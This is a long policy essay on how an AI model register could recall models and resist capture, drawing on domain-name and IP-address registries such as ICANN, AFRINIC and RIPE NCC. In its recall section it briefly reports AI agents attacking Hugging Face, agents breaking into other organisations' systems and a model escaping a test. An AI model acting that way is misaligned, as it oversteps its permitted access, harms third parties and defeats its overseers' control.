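Northfield can switch off Heron in minutes. It runs the model for customers of its own website, and it can tell its two cloud companies to stop offering the model. A deleted domain name keeps working for two days because of stored answers, but Heron has no such delay. Either cloud company could also stop offering Heron on its own, but its customers could then move to the other.

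Heron runs whether or not it is on a register, so a government would normally have to order one of these companies to act. The government would have to specify exactly what the order covered. If only version 1.2 was faulty, Northfield could go back to 1.1 and most customers would notice little. If the fault was in the original training, every version would have to be withdrawn, including the one the insurer had adapted.

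Cancelling an evaluator's licence would be much easier for a government, because developers could hire another firm to test their models, just as Trustname's customers could move to another registrar.

Switching off the public service doesn't stop Northfield from using Heron itself. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents internally, so a ban on selling the model would not have stopped any of the 1,200 agents. To stop this, a regulator would need power over internal use, which the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would provide.

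### Downloaded weights

Heron Mini, Northfield's smaller model, is a harder case because anyone could download it. Northfield can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people find them, but copies kept circulating. In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Other users soon posted copies, but programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until their owners pointed them to one.

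A recall order would still have some effect. Hospitals and banks would stop using the model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which matters for models too big for a home computer. But the people most likely to obey are those doing the least harm. A security firm that uses Heron Mini to detect phishing emails would have to find a replacement, while a criminal who uses it to write them has no reason to delete it.

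Northfield can't repair the copies either. If it finds a way to stop Heron from helping with cyberattacks, it can update the hosted version for everyone overnight. People who downloaded Mini will get the fix only if they choose to install it, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

For an open-weight model, a government's last good chance to intervene is before release. This strengthens the case for testing such models in advance, or even requiring a licence, because the usual argument for releasing first and correcting later works only if somebody can correct the mistake.

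### The European Union's power to recall

The European Union has the most explicit power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawing a product normally stops new customers from getting it, while a recall also reaches customers who already have it.

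The Commission cannot shut off a model itself. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in EU courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Registrars have more protection, because requesting arbitration delays their termination.

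The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Commission learned of the attack from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

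The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and openness.

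On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If the Commission doesn't know, it could hardly draft a precise recall order. The Act already requires it to publish a list of models, which would help if the entries included versions.

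By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. These doubts are reasonable, because the measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern models on the market.

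In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who wanted the Commission to be ready to escalate to fines and removal from the market. Three months after the first requests, the Commission was still gathering information and seems not to have restricted or recalled any model. ICANN terminated Trustname less than three months after sending its first breach notice, though it had been dealing with Trustname for months before that and the case was far simpler.

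### When a widely used model disappears overnight

Italy has tried something close to a sudden withdrawal. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools for bypassing the block.

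The quick recovery is encouraging, but ChatGPT was only four months old, and few businesses had built anything on it. A hospital that has used Heron for two years might have it draft discharge letters and check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The letters can wait a few days, but the prescription checks can't, and staff who have come to rely on Heron for them may miss errors they would once have caught.

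The hospital and every other customer could switch to another model, but their staff would have to test the replacement in a hurry. If Heron handled 30% of the market's requests, its competitors would suddenly need to handle 43% more requests, and they might not have enough chips. Some customers would turn to open models with weaker safeguards. Withdrawing an unsafe model could therefore make people less safe for a while, even if it was the right decision.

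These costs make it tempting never to use the power. Suppose withdrawing Heron would cost its customers €50 million a day and Northfield needs 30 days to fix it, for a total of €1.5 billion. Suppose also that officials see a 1% chance that the fault would cause €100 billion of damage in that time, an expected loss of €1 billion. They would leave Heron running, because withdrawing it would cost more than the expected damage. Northfield could make the same calculation, so it would have little reason to fear a withdrawal.

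Suppose instead that they made Northfield go back to the previous version, which is a little worse and would cost customers €5 million a day. The total would be €150 million, and the order would clearly be worthwhile. A regulator could also stop Northfield from taking new customers, turn off the feature that lets Heron run software, or limit the model to vetted customers. Measures like these would handle most faults, leaving complete withdrawal for emergencies.

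ICANN's record also suggests that large companies are harder to remove. Most of the registrars it terminates have few or no customers. Data escrow lets ICANN threaten a larger registrar more credibly than it could at the time of RegisterFly, but terminating GoDaddy would still be very hard.

Developers may also hide their problems. Regulators learn about many incidents from the companies themselves, and a company that expects a recall will be slower to report an incident. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by treating honest reports more leniently than concealment. An AI regulator could do the same by reserving its harshest measures for developers that hide an incident or ignore an order.

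Developers should also prepare in advance for a model's withdrawal. When Northfield registers its model Heron, it could file a plan that names the earlier version that would take over, the customers who would need more time, and the people at each cloud company who could carry out an order at any hour. The regulator could then rehearse the switch with Northfield once a year, at a time when few customers are using Heron.

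## Capture of a registry

A registry is captured when an interest it should serve impartially, or restrain, gains control of the registry or its rules. This can happen without bribery or lawbreaking.

Suppose officials ask Northfield how their register should define a new version of a model, because nobody in the office knows the subject as well. If Northfield proposes a definition and the office publishes it for comment and then applies it to everyone, Northfield has had ordinary influence. It would be capture if the definition exempted the one method Northfield uses to update Heron, and officials accepted it over smaller developers' objections because Northfield pays 40% of their budget.

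Two questions help to show whether somebody has captured a registry. Would the registry have decided the same way for a small registrant with the same arguments? Can the losers get the decision reversed by somebody the winner doesn't control, such as a judge, or the voters at the next election? If the answer to both is no, somebody has captured the registry, at least on that matter. The best evidence on the first question is how the registry has treated large and small registrants.

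Control can arrive by three routes:

- A registrant collects enough votes in a registry that its members run, or sues the registry until it gives way.
- The industry uses the fees it pays as a lever.
- The registry's staff or board run it for their own benefit, or for that of a future employer.

AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa, has had most of its trouble from the first route, and ICANN's critics complain about the other two.

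### Six million addresses

AFRINIC issued a first block of addresses to Cloud Innovation, Lu Heng's Seychelles company, in July 2013, and three more over the next three years. The four blocks contain 6,291,456 addresses, according to the consultant Emmanuel Vitus in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. That is about 5% of all the addresses AFRINIC manages. Cloud Innovation's blocks would be worth about $126 million at the average price for the first half of 2026, and would have been worth $280 million to $380 million at the prices of late 2021.

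On 10 March 2021 AFRINIC wrote to Cloud Innovation that the company was breaking its service agreement, according to *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* by Kayihura (2022), AFRINIC's chief executive at the time. A contributor to the ARIN mailing list (2021) explained the case against the company: it had said that it mostly leased the addresses out instead of connecting customers itself, AFRINIC had not issued them for that purpose, and some were in use outside Africa.

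Cloud Innovation went to the Supreme Court of Mauritius, where AFRINIC is incorporated. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* gives this sequence:

- **March 2021:** Cloud Innovation won an injunction that stopped AFRINIC from taking the addresses back.
- **7 July:** The court ruled for AFRINIC. Cloud Innovation appealed, and AFRINIC promised to keep obeying the injunction until the court had decided the appeal.
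- **23 July:** Cloud Innovation applied to freeze AFRINIC's accounts at two banks and got a provisional order. The court declared the order void on 15 October, twelve weeks later.
- **3 September:** Cloud Innovation tried to seize all 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet given out. The court dismissed this within four days.
- **December:** The court granted Cloud Innovation another injunction.

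Cloud Innovation lost its appeal in February 2022, but it says a 2021 order still prevents AFRINIC from ending its membership or reclaiming the addresses.

AFRINIC's list has 59 cases between June 2020 and October 2023. Cloud Innovation brought 32 of them, and LARUS, Lu's leasing firm, brought another five. One was for $1.8 billion in compensation and another was for $80 million for defamation. AFRINIC compiled the list, so its remarks deserve some caution, but the list gives case numbers and includes cases AFRINIC lost.

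In July 2022, Lu told European network operators in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* that the court had not found Cloud Innovation to be a vexatious litigant, meaning one who sues merely to harass. He also said that his quarrel was with AFRINIC's leaders, and that his businesses depend on a working registry. AFRINIC (2026) still calls the proceedings "frivolous and vexatious". Some of the applications were clearly not frivolous, since judges granted them, and a company whose main asset is an entry in a registry has good reason to defend that entry.

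### Receivership and two elections

By 2022 AFRINIC had too few directors to make valid decisions. In March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the court for a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under a judge's supervision. On 12 September the court appointed Vasoodayven Virasami, the official receiver of Mauritius. According to ICANN (2023), he was to preserve the status quo, hold an election for a new board and get a chief executive appointed. Gowtamsingh Dabee replaced him in February 2025.

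Dabee's first attempt at an election went badly. The committee that chose the candidates consisted of English barristers and included nobody from Africa. In April members discovered that Cloud Innovation was the only one of more than 2,000 address holders listed on AFRINIC's entry in the Mauritian company register. ICANN asked the court to replace the committee's chair and make Dabee explain the entry. On 19 June the court held that ICANN had no right to bring the case because it isn't a member. The judge left the committee unchanged and accepted Dabee's offer to publish an explanation. AFRINIC and ICANN each described the outcome as a success.

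The voting rules were worse, because AFRINIC's bylaws let one member carry proxies for at most five others, but Dabee also accepted powers of attorney without limit. On 23 June people arrived with large stacks of them, and some members who came to vote said somebody had already lodged a document in their name. Officials suspended the vote at 17:32. Dabee found one forged power of attorney and then annulled the whole election.

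ICANN (2025) set out these reports in three letters to Dabee. It also described emails from the Number Resource Society, a campaign group with direct ties to Lu, that recommended candidates and suggested the group had seen the list of voters. ICANN didn't say who had forged the document, and Dabee said he couldn't formally report the extent of the irregularities. ICANN isn't a neutral observer, because it recognises AFRINIC and wants to keep the system of five RIRs intact. It has also come under suspicion itself, and in May 2026 it had to deny funding any work on AFRINIC's elections by Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development in Africa (ICANN, 2026).

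In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC under a liquidator of its choice, according to AFRINIC (2025). The company argued that AFRINIC was beyond reform and that the European or North American registry should take over, BTW Media reported. ICANN understands that Lu funds BTW Media. ICANN called the petition an attempt by one member to gain control for commercial reasons.

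The court gave Dabee until 30 September to hold another election, according to ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet providers. This one produced a board. AFRINIC reports a record turnout and says that Cloud Innovation has asked the court to invalidate the directors' appointment. On 8 October 2025, Dabee applied to end the receivership. Cloud Innovation objected, and he was still acting as receiver a year later.

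The petition is also still pending. The court let ICANN join the case in May 2026. Vitus writes that the court later reinstated the petition after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained an absence, and that a judge he doesn't name expects it back in court in February 2027. He found no published order setting that date.

### Who counts as a member

The latest dispute is again about the company register. An organisation that holds addresses is a "resource member" and can vote for the board. A company's register of members is a separate list, kept under Mauritian company law, and being on it can bring rights like a shareholder's.

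On 11 June 2025 the Supreme Court ordered AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to that register, and Dabee promised in writing to do so within 15 days. Eight days later, a judge in the case ICANN had brought described Cloud Innovation as simply a resource member. The two sides have relied on different rulings ever since. BTW Media says the entry appeared on 13 May 2026 and was gone by 22 May.

Cloud Innovation's membership entry reappeared with the date 9 October 2026. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that on 29 October Dabee demanded that the registrar of companies remove it and copied the demand to the prime minister and the attorney general. Lu (2026), in *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, answers that Dabee should have gone back to the court. He adds that Dabee owes his job to a case that Cloud Innovation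 could bring only because it had a member's rights. Lu concedes that an earlier listing put the company in the wrong category, one that the bylaws associate with directors, but says that it did not give him a seat on the board.

The written order, as Nkosi reports it, supports Lu only on the point that his company belongs on the register, and it doesn't explain why the other 2,000 address holders are missing. If they all had the same entry, nobody would gain an advantage, but one member with a shareholder's rights among 2,000 without them could have a great deal of power.

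Cloud Innovation hasn't captured AFRINIC as a whole. It lost most of the cases on AFRINIC's list, and Dabee went on issuing addresses to other networks over its objections. But it still holds its 6.3 million addresses more than five years after AFRINIC tried to enforce its rules. A member with 256 addresses, worth about $5,000, could not have paid for the first month of this litigation. AFRINIC puts its own legal costs in the millions of dollars, and each million is more than $400 per member. In practice, AFRINIC's limits on who may lease addresses bind small members but not a member that can afford to sue.

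### New rules for the regional registries

AFRINIC's troubles showed that the other RIRs could do little when one of them failed. The ASO AC, a council drawn from all five regions, has now finished the *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* to replace the RIRs' 2001 rules. It lets ICANN remove an RIR with the support of two thirds of the others, which means three of the four. The earlier draft required all four.

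| AFRINIC's problem | What the document provides | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| No working board from 2022 | An audit at least every five years, and extra reviews at the request of ICANN, most of the other RIRs, or 15% of members | An official finding, though everyone already knew |
| Dozens of lawsuits | A fair way for members to settle disputes, such as arbitration | Fewer court cases, but judges could still grant injunctions |
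| Fear that one member would take over | A duty to prevent any person or group of companies from controlling the RIR | Grounds for a review, but no power over an election |
| A petition to dissolve the registry | A standby operator, which regularly receives copies of the records and can take over for 90 days at a time | Services could continue |
| No recovery after years of help | Removal by ICANN with the support of three other RIRs | A successor, if the courts let AFRINIC hand over |

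The council delivered this text to the heads of the RIRs on 28 July 2026. In early September, the NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* listed approval for the last quarter of the year, but the RIRs and ICANN still had to agree on how to approve it. The 2001 rules remain in place until they approve the new text.

The audits would probably have changed little. ICANN already had procedures for reviewing an RIR by December 2024. In the summer of 2025 it sent AFRINIC three letters in four weeks threatening a review, but it had not begun one by the last letter. Its difficulty was that a court controlled AFRINIC, and ICANN's findings can't overrule a judge. The new document wouldn't change this, since it requires every RIR to have its headquarters in its own region, where it would be subject to a local court.

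The standby operator would have been much more useful. Three weeks after Dabee had promised to find out whether the registry had working backups, ICANN was still asking him, and the petition to dissolve AFRINIC had already been filed. A copy held by another RIR would have removed that worry. The 90-day period looks short for litigation in Mauritius, though ICANN and three of the other RIRs could renew it. If AFRINIC had stopped working when the petition arrived, they would have had to renew it six times before February 2027.

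Removing AFRINIC might have suited Cloud Innovation, which wanted another RIR to take over. RIPE NCC, one of the two RIRs it proposed, permits leasing, which AFRINIC doesn't. Removal would be a defence against capture only if the successor kept AFRINIC's rules. Under NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*, nobody could amend the governance document during an emergency or while a removal is pending, so the other RIRs couldn't change the procedure during a case.

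AFRINIC is also rewriting its constitution. In *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test*, Vitus (2026) broadly supports the draft. He had refused to comment on an earlier round because he thought an organisation in crisis might make its emergency arrangements permanent. AFRINIC says that Cloud Innovation objects to any change to the bylaws.

### Who pays ICANN

ICANN has thousands of paying customers, but one registry and one registrar supply more than a third of its income. The fees registrars pay also need the approval of registrars that together pay two thirds of the total, so a few large companies that pay just over a third could block them.

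Critics of this arrangement often point to .com. In March 2020 ICANN agreed that Verisign could raise the wholesale price by up to 7% in four years out of every six. Verisign also promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on the security of the domain name system. By September 2024 the price had risen from $7.85 to $10.26, an increase worth about $410 million a year across all of today's .com names.

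Verisign's payment to ICANN is weak evidence of capture, though it looks bad. The US Department of Commerce had already loosened the limit on .com prices in 2018. In 2019 ICANN removed price limits altogether from .org and some smaller domain endings, whose registries made no such payment. Verisign therefore got nothing that ICANN refused to smaller registries. Thousands of people who pay for names objected to both changes, but ICANN went ahead with them anyway.

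### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit, owns Public Interest Registry, which runs .org and provides most of the society's income. In November 2019 the society announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than 10 million names ended in .org, many of them owned by charities. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices less than five months earlier.

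Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, advised Ethos, and another former senior ICANN official worked there. These links show how people who have run a registry system can later profit from knowing it, but they don't prove that anyone at ICANN removed the price limit to help a buyer.

The society argued that a large endowment would be safer than relying on one business. Its opponents expected higher prices and disliked the $360 million of debt that the plan would put on the registry. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the price double.

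The charities could not veto the new owner, but ICANN could, because its contract with the registry required its consent. On 15 April 2020 Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, urged ICANN to refuse. His letter mattered because ICANN is a Californian non-profit and his office supervised it. ICANN's board refused on 30 April, citing the debt and the change from a non-profit to a company that would answer to investors.

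Nobody can know whether ICANN's board would have refused the sale without that letter. The sale failed because ICANN, which was outside the registry, had the legal power to block it, and someone outside ICANN could hold the board to account for its decision.

### Winning a case against ICANN

A company that thinks ICANN has broken its own bylaws can ask for an independent review, in which outside arbitrators hear the case. Sophia Bekele argues in CircleID that this protection is hollow, because claimants spend millions of dollars on lawyers and get no real remedy even when they win. She is a claimant herself through her company, DotConnectAfrica, which wanted to run .africa.

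In 2015 a panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws when it stopped the application for .africa from Bekele's company, DotConnectAfrica, and told ICANN to resume the evaluation. ICANN did so, then rejected the application because the company lacked enough support from African governments. A South African registry backed by the African Union got .africa instead. DotConnectAfrica sued, but a California court dismissed the case because the company had told the panel that it had no right to go to court. Bekele says the review uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff that no trial has examined.

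Her other examples vary in strength. Dot Registry won its review, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in costs, but the company still didn't get .inc, .llc or .llp. The registrar Namecheap challenged the removal of price limits on .org and .info. It won on ICANN's lack of openness, but the limits didn't come back. A panel dismissed the .persiangulf case in January 2026, after eleven years and $274,000 in panel fees, because the claimant had ceased to exist in 2018. That case is embarrassing, but nobody won it, so it isn't evidence of what winners get. Amazon won a review over .amazon in 2017 and now runs that domain.

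Charles Mok, whom Bekele was criticising, accepted her examples as "no doubt true". They show that a panel can find a breach and leave its result in place, since the party that wins the case usually gets a fresh decision from the organisation that made the first one. The examples are not evidence that any particular interest controls ICANN. On the second check, ICANN has an outside judge, but a weak one.

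### A register with a dozen developers

An AI register would be easier to capture than AFRINIC in most respects. Cloud Innovation is one of more than 2,000 AFRINIC members. A frontier register might list a dozen companies, a few of them with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. If the register cost $20 million a year to run, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in that amount every three and a half hours.

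A government office has no members to elect its board, and a hostile registrant can't ask a court to dissolve it. But a registrant could still use lawsuits to delay enforcement. Cloud Innovation kept its addresses for years without winning its main case, and an AI developer would need a much shorter delay. If Northfield persuaded a judge to suspend an order against Heron 1.2 for 18 months, the company would probably have replaced that version before the court reached a decision.

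The leverage companies gain from paying fees depends on who sets the fees. New York will divide its costs among developers by law, so no developer can bargain by withholding its share. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration negotiates its targets with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees that pay for roughly two thirds of its work on new medicines. The companies have obtained faster reviews this way, but patients wanted those too, so it is hard to say whether this is capture. A similar negotiation over AI would involve perhaps five companies, which could easily agree on a position among themselves.

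Developers would most likely capture a registry through its reliance on their knowledge. The EU's unit for evaluating models is small, and the people best able to join it work for the developers. Officials who have to ask a developer such as Northfield which tests matter will tend to see the subject as it does, and some of them will hope to work there later. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and outsiders may not notice it.

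A captured registry can have strict rules. A filing that costs $5 million to prepare is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10% for a newcomer with $50 million. Large developers might therefore support a demanding registry, and officials who took their support as a sign of good faith could protect them from competition without meaning to.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

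Standby operators have the best record. Since the RegisterFly affair, ICANN has used its escrow programme to move customers away from failed registrars. ICANN also keeps emergency registries under contract for generic domain endings, and it first used one in December 2017, when Britain's Nominet took over the small ending .wed. An AI register would be tiny, so a second agency could hold a copy and update it every night. Nobody could then threaten to make the records disappear, though the confidential parts would need strong protection and the copy wouldn't replace experienced inspectors.

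There is good evidence for not letting companies choose the inspectors they pay for. In the Indian trial of pollution auditors, paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random made them much more honest. An AI registry could do the same by collecting a fixed levy from developers and giving them no say in who inspects them. Full public funding would go further, but neither ICANN nor any RIR has tried it, so their history can't show whether it works. Public funding would also deal only with capture through money. AFRINIC is funded by fees from thousands of members, and although none of them could cut off its income, one still paralysed it.

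Immunity from lawsuits would have prevented the freezing of AFRINIC's accounts and the $1.8 billion claim against it. It would also have removed the only forum that AFRINIC's leaders didn't control. ICANN has something close to immunity from companies that apply for new domain endings, because they must promise not to sue, and Bekele's case shows what they lose. It seems better to protect a registry's money and records from seizure by private claimants while still letting judges overturn its decisions. Government agencies in most countries already have roughly this protection, which is a reason to have one run the register.

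Term limits have the weakest support. AFRINIC's directors serve staggered three-year terms. After elections stopped, terms expired until too few directors remained to act. AFRINIC says directors whose terms had expired were still managing it in 2024. Any limit on terms needs a rule about who serves when an election fails. Bans on moving straight from a registry to a company it deals with usually last a year or two, which would have been too short to cover Chehadé, who had left ICANN more than three years before the .org sale.

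The office could easily publish every exemption and extension it grants, with the reasons and the name of the developer that asked. With a dozen developers, a journalist or a rejected newcomer could compare all the decisions in an afternoon and see whether Northfield had received something that a smaller company with the same case had not.

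## Pressure from governments and courts

A registry comes under enforcement pressure when somebody demands that it use its control of identifiers to punish conduct unrelated to them. For example, a court might order Verisign, the registry for .com, to delete example.com because its owner hasn't paid taxes. A registrar that suspends the name because the owner gave false contact details is instead enforcing a rule about names. Phishing is a borderline case, since a fraudster who registers a name that resembles a bank's is using the name itself to deceive people.

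### Ukraine's requests

Four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Ukrainian deputy prime minister asked ICANN for sanctions. In a letter dated 28 February, Fedorov (2022) wanted it to:

- remove the Russian endings .ru, .рф and .su from the root zone, permanently or for a time
- help to revoke the security certificates of websites under those endings
- shut down four root server machines in Moscow and St Petersburg

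Fedorov also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw every IP address held by its Russian members. He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that made atrocities possible, and that if Russia's domain endings stopped working, Russians would look for reliable information on sites with other endings.

On 2 March, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off. Göran Marby, its chief executive at the time, said it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* reports that he described ICANN's job as keeping the workings of the internet out of politics.

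RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March to take the addresses back, saying it had no mandate to do so because it follows Dutch law and the policies its community makes. It expected that taking them back would have little immediate effect on Russian traffic, since networks decide for themselves what to carry. Deleting the records would also make it harder for operators to tell where traffic came from, and people everywhere would trust the remaining records less. RIPE NCC promised that Ukrainian members who couldn't pay their bills would keep their addresses.

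The same day, a group that included ICANN's founding president, one of its serving directors and a board member of RIPE NCC published its own analysis, which ten Oever (2022), in *statement on infrastructure governance sanctions regime*, sent to the RIPE mailing list. The group went through Ukraine's requests and added one that Fedorov hadn't made, which was to alter the signed routing records (RPKI):

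| Measure | Effect on the Russian state | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Remove .ru | Small, since military networks probably don't rely on foreign name servers | Civilians lose websites and email, and Russia sets up a rival root |
| Revoke certificates | Small, since it can get new ones from an issuer it controls | Customers of Russian banks become easier to defraud |
| Shut down root servers | None, since any name server can hold a copy of the root zone | None |
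| Withdraw addresses | Small, since the old holder can go on using them | The next holder has to compete with the old one |
| Make military routes invalid in RPKI | Considerable | Networks might stop using RPKI, which would make routing less secure for everyone |

Of these five measures, only the last would have done much harm to the Russian military, and it could have wrecked the system that the measure itself relied on. The group recommended a voluntary blocklist instead. Many of its members run parts of the internet and don't want governments to direct them, but its technical points are sound and are consistent with what happens when a regional registry deletes a block of addresses.

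### Sanctions since 2022

RIPE NCC could refuse a Ukrainian minister's request, but as a Dutch association it has to obey European Union sanctions, and violations can carry up to five years in prison. In 2020 it asked the Dutch foreign ministry whether IP addresses counted as "economic resources", which a sanctioned person may not receive. The ministry eventually confirmed that they did, according to CENTR, the association of Europe's country-code registries.

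When RIPE NCC finds that EU sanctions apply to a holder, it freezes the registration. The holder can't obtain more addresses or transfer the ones it has, but it stays on the register and its network keeps running. If a holder won't cooperate with the checks or can't produce the documents, RIPE NCC puts it "on hold", with the same restrictions.

As of 2 July 2026, RIPE NCC had frozen 25 holders and put 16 on hold, meaning it had not confirmed that sanctions applied to those 16 (RIPE NCC, 2026). Together the 41 holders had 4,833,536 IPv4 addresses. Two Iranian members, both on hold, had 90% of those addresses. Only four of the holders were Russian. None of the four was a full member, and together they had 1,024 addresses.

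The Russian figure is low partly because in 2022 the EU exempted from its sanctions resources that are "strictly necessary for the provision of electronic communication services" in Russia, Ukraine and the EU. The Dutch authorities confirmed a year later that this covered IP addresses (Fragkouli, 2023, *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*). *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic* (Curaçao Chronicle, 2024) reports that from September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether sanctions required blocking internet providers in the occupied parts of Ukraine, and that the Dutch government decided they didn't.

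Even this mild form of sanction affects many address holders who aren't under sanctions. By July 2026, RIPE NCC's software had flagged 2,172 possible matches with sanctions lists, and staff had cleared 2,021 of them. A holder can't buy, sell or obtain addresses while its case is open, and 110 holders were still waiting at that point. An AI registry that checked developers' owners against sanctions lists would have far fewer names to process, but a false match could delay a product launch.

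A freeze also comes too late if the holder expects it and moves its addresses first. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes how Stark Industries, a hosting company with many criminal customers, moved its addresses to new companies ahead of EU sanctions. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, blames this partly on the lack of "meaningful intervention by RIPE NCC". RIPE NCC had no sanction to apply yet, so to intervene it would have had to judge a member's customers on its own initiative. Its neutrality, which had protected Russian civilians in 2022, gave Stark time to move the addresses.

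### Seizures of .com names

American courts have shown much less restraint with Verisign. In February 2012 a federal court in Maryland let investigators take control of bodog.com, a gambling site run by Canadians (Bloomberg Law, *Canada-Based Bodog.com Domain Name Seized in Maryland for Gambling Crimes*, 2012). Bodog had registered the name through a company in Vancouver. People had previously thought a foreign registrar and foreign servers were enough to keep a name out of reach of American courts (Geist, 2012).

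The investigators didn't need the registrar. A seizure of this kind works as follows:

1. Investigators persuade a judge that somebody probably used the name in a crime.
2. They serve the warrant on Verisign.
3. Verisign replaces the name servers in its entry with the government's and locks the entry, so that nobody can transfer the name.
4. Visitors see a notice of seizure while the courts decide whether the government may keep the name.

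A spokeswoman for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement said the agency could seize any .com, .net or .org name because the companies that run those endings are in the United States (TechSpot, *US says it can seize any .com domain*). The government has continued to seize names. In an affidavit for 13 names linked to the Lebanese group Hezbollah, the Justice Department (2023) sorted them by registry, with eight at Verisign and five at Public Interest Registry, which runs .org. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized four names used by Iran's intelligence ministry. Two of them ended in .to, Tonga's country code, so a foreign ending doesn't guarantee protection from US seizure.

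After another takedown at Verisign in July 2026, network operators discussed how to avoid the next one. One suggestion was to use a top-level domain run by a company outside the United States. But Beecher (2026) acknowledged in the message *New DNS vulnerability* that the name would then be subject to the law of that company's country.

Private litigants have also tried to take control of a country's entire top-level domain. Americans who had won judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks asked a US court to make ICANN hand over .ir. Lawfare's *Seizing Iran's Domain Name* explains their argument that .ir is an Iranian asset and ICANN is a California corporation. An appeals court refused in 2016 because of the harm to third parties, including the many ordinary people with .ir domain names. The court could have ruled the other way, and ICANN would then have had to obey or appeal.

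### The Dutch police order of 2011

In November 2011 the FBI was pursuing a gang whose malware, DNSChanger, sent users of infected computers to false websites. To stop the gang from transferring its IP addresses, the FBI obtained a US court order that forbade changes to the registrations. The judge meant the order to bind every regional internet registry in the world. ARIN, the registry in Virginia, complied without argument, according to the Internet Governance Project.

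RIPE NCC, in Amsterdam, didn't have to obey an American judge, so the FBI asked the Dutch police for help. The police ordered RIPE NCC to lock four blocks of addresses from 8 November 2011 to 22 March 2012 (RIPE NCC, 2011). RIPE NCC complied, but after taking legal advice it removed the lock on 10 January 2012, ten weeks early. The only reason it gave was "insufficient legal grounding" for the order (RIPE NCC, 2012).

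RIPE NCC also sued the Dutch state to find out what it would have to do next time. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Court Says RIPE NCC Has No Standing in Ghostclick Case* (2013), the police had relied on a very general article of the Police Act, and the prosecutor had reserved the right to seize RIPE NCC's "administration" without saying what that included. In February 2013 the court dismissed the case because it saw no concrete threat of seizure, without considering whether the order had been lawful. RIPE NCC told members in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement* (2013) that it had decided an appeal wasn't worth the time and money.

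RIPE NCC's rules have since become clearer. Under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026), it changes a registry entry for the police only if Dutch law compels it to. Police elsewhere in the EU can use a new regulation to obtain or preserve electronic evidence. When they do, RIPE NCC may not tell the member concerned. For anything else, foreign police must go through the Dutch authorities under legal assistance treaties.

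RIPE NCC received 99 requests from law enforcement in 2025, according to its *Law Enforcement Authorities Requests 2025* (2026). Eight were binding Dutch requests for confidential information, up from a previous high of two in a year, and it complied with all of them. It refused a foreign agency's request to change the country shown for one of its members. Another 81 requests were about who was using a particular address, which only the network operator would know.

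### Why the home country matters

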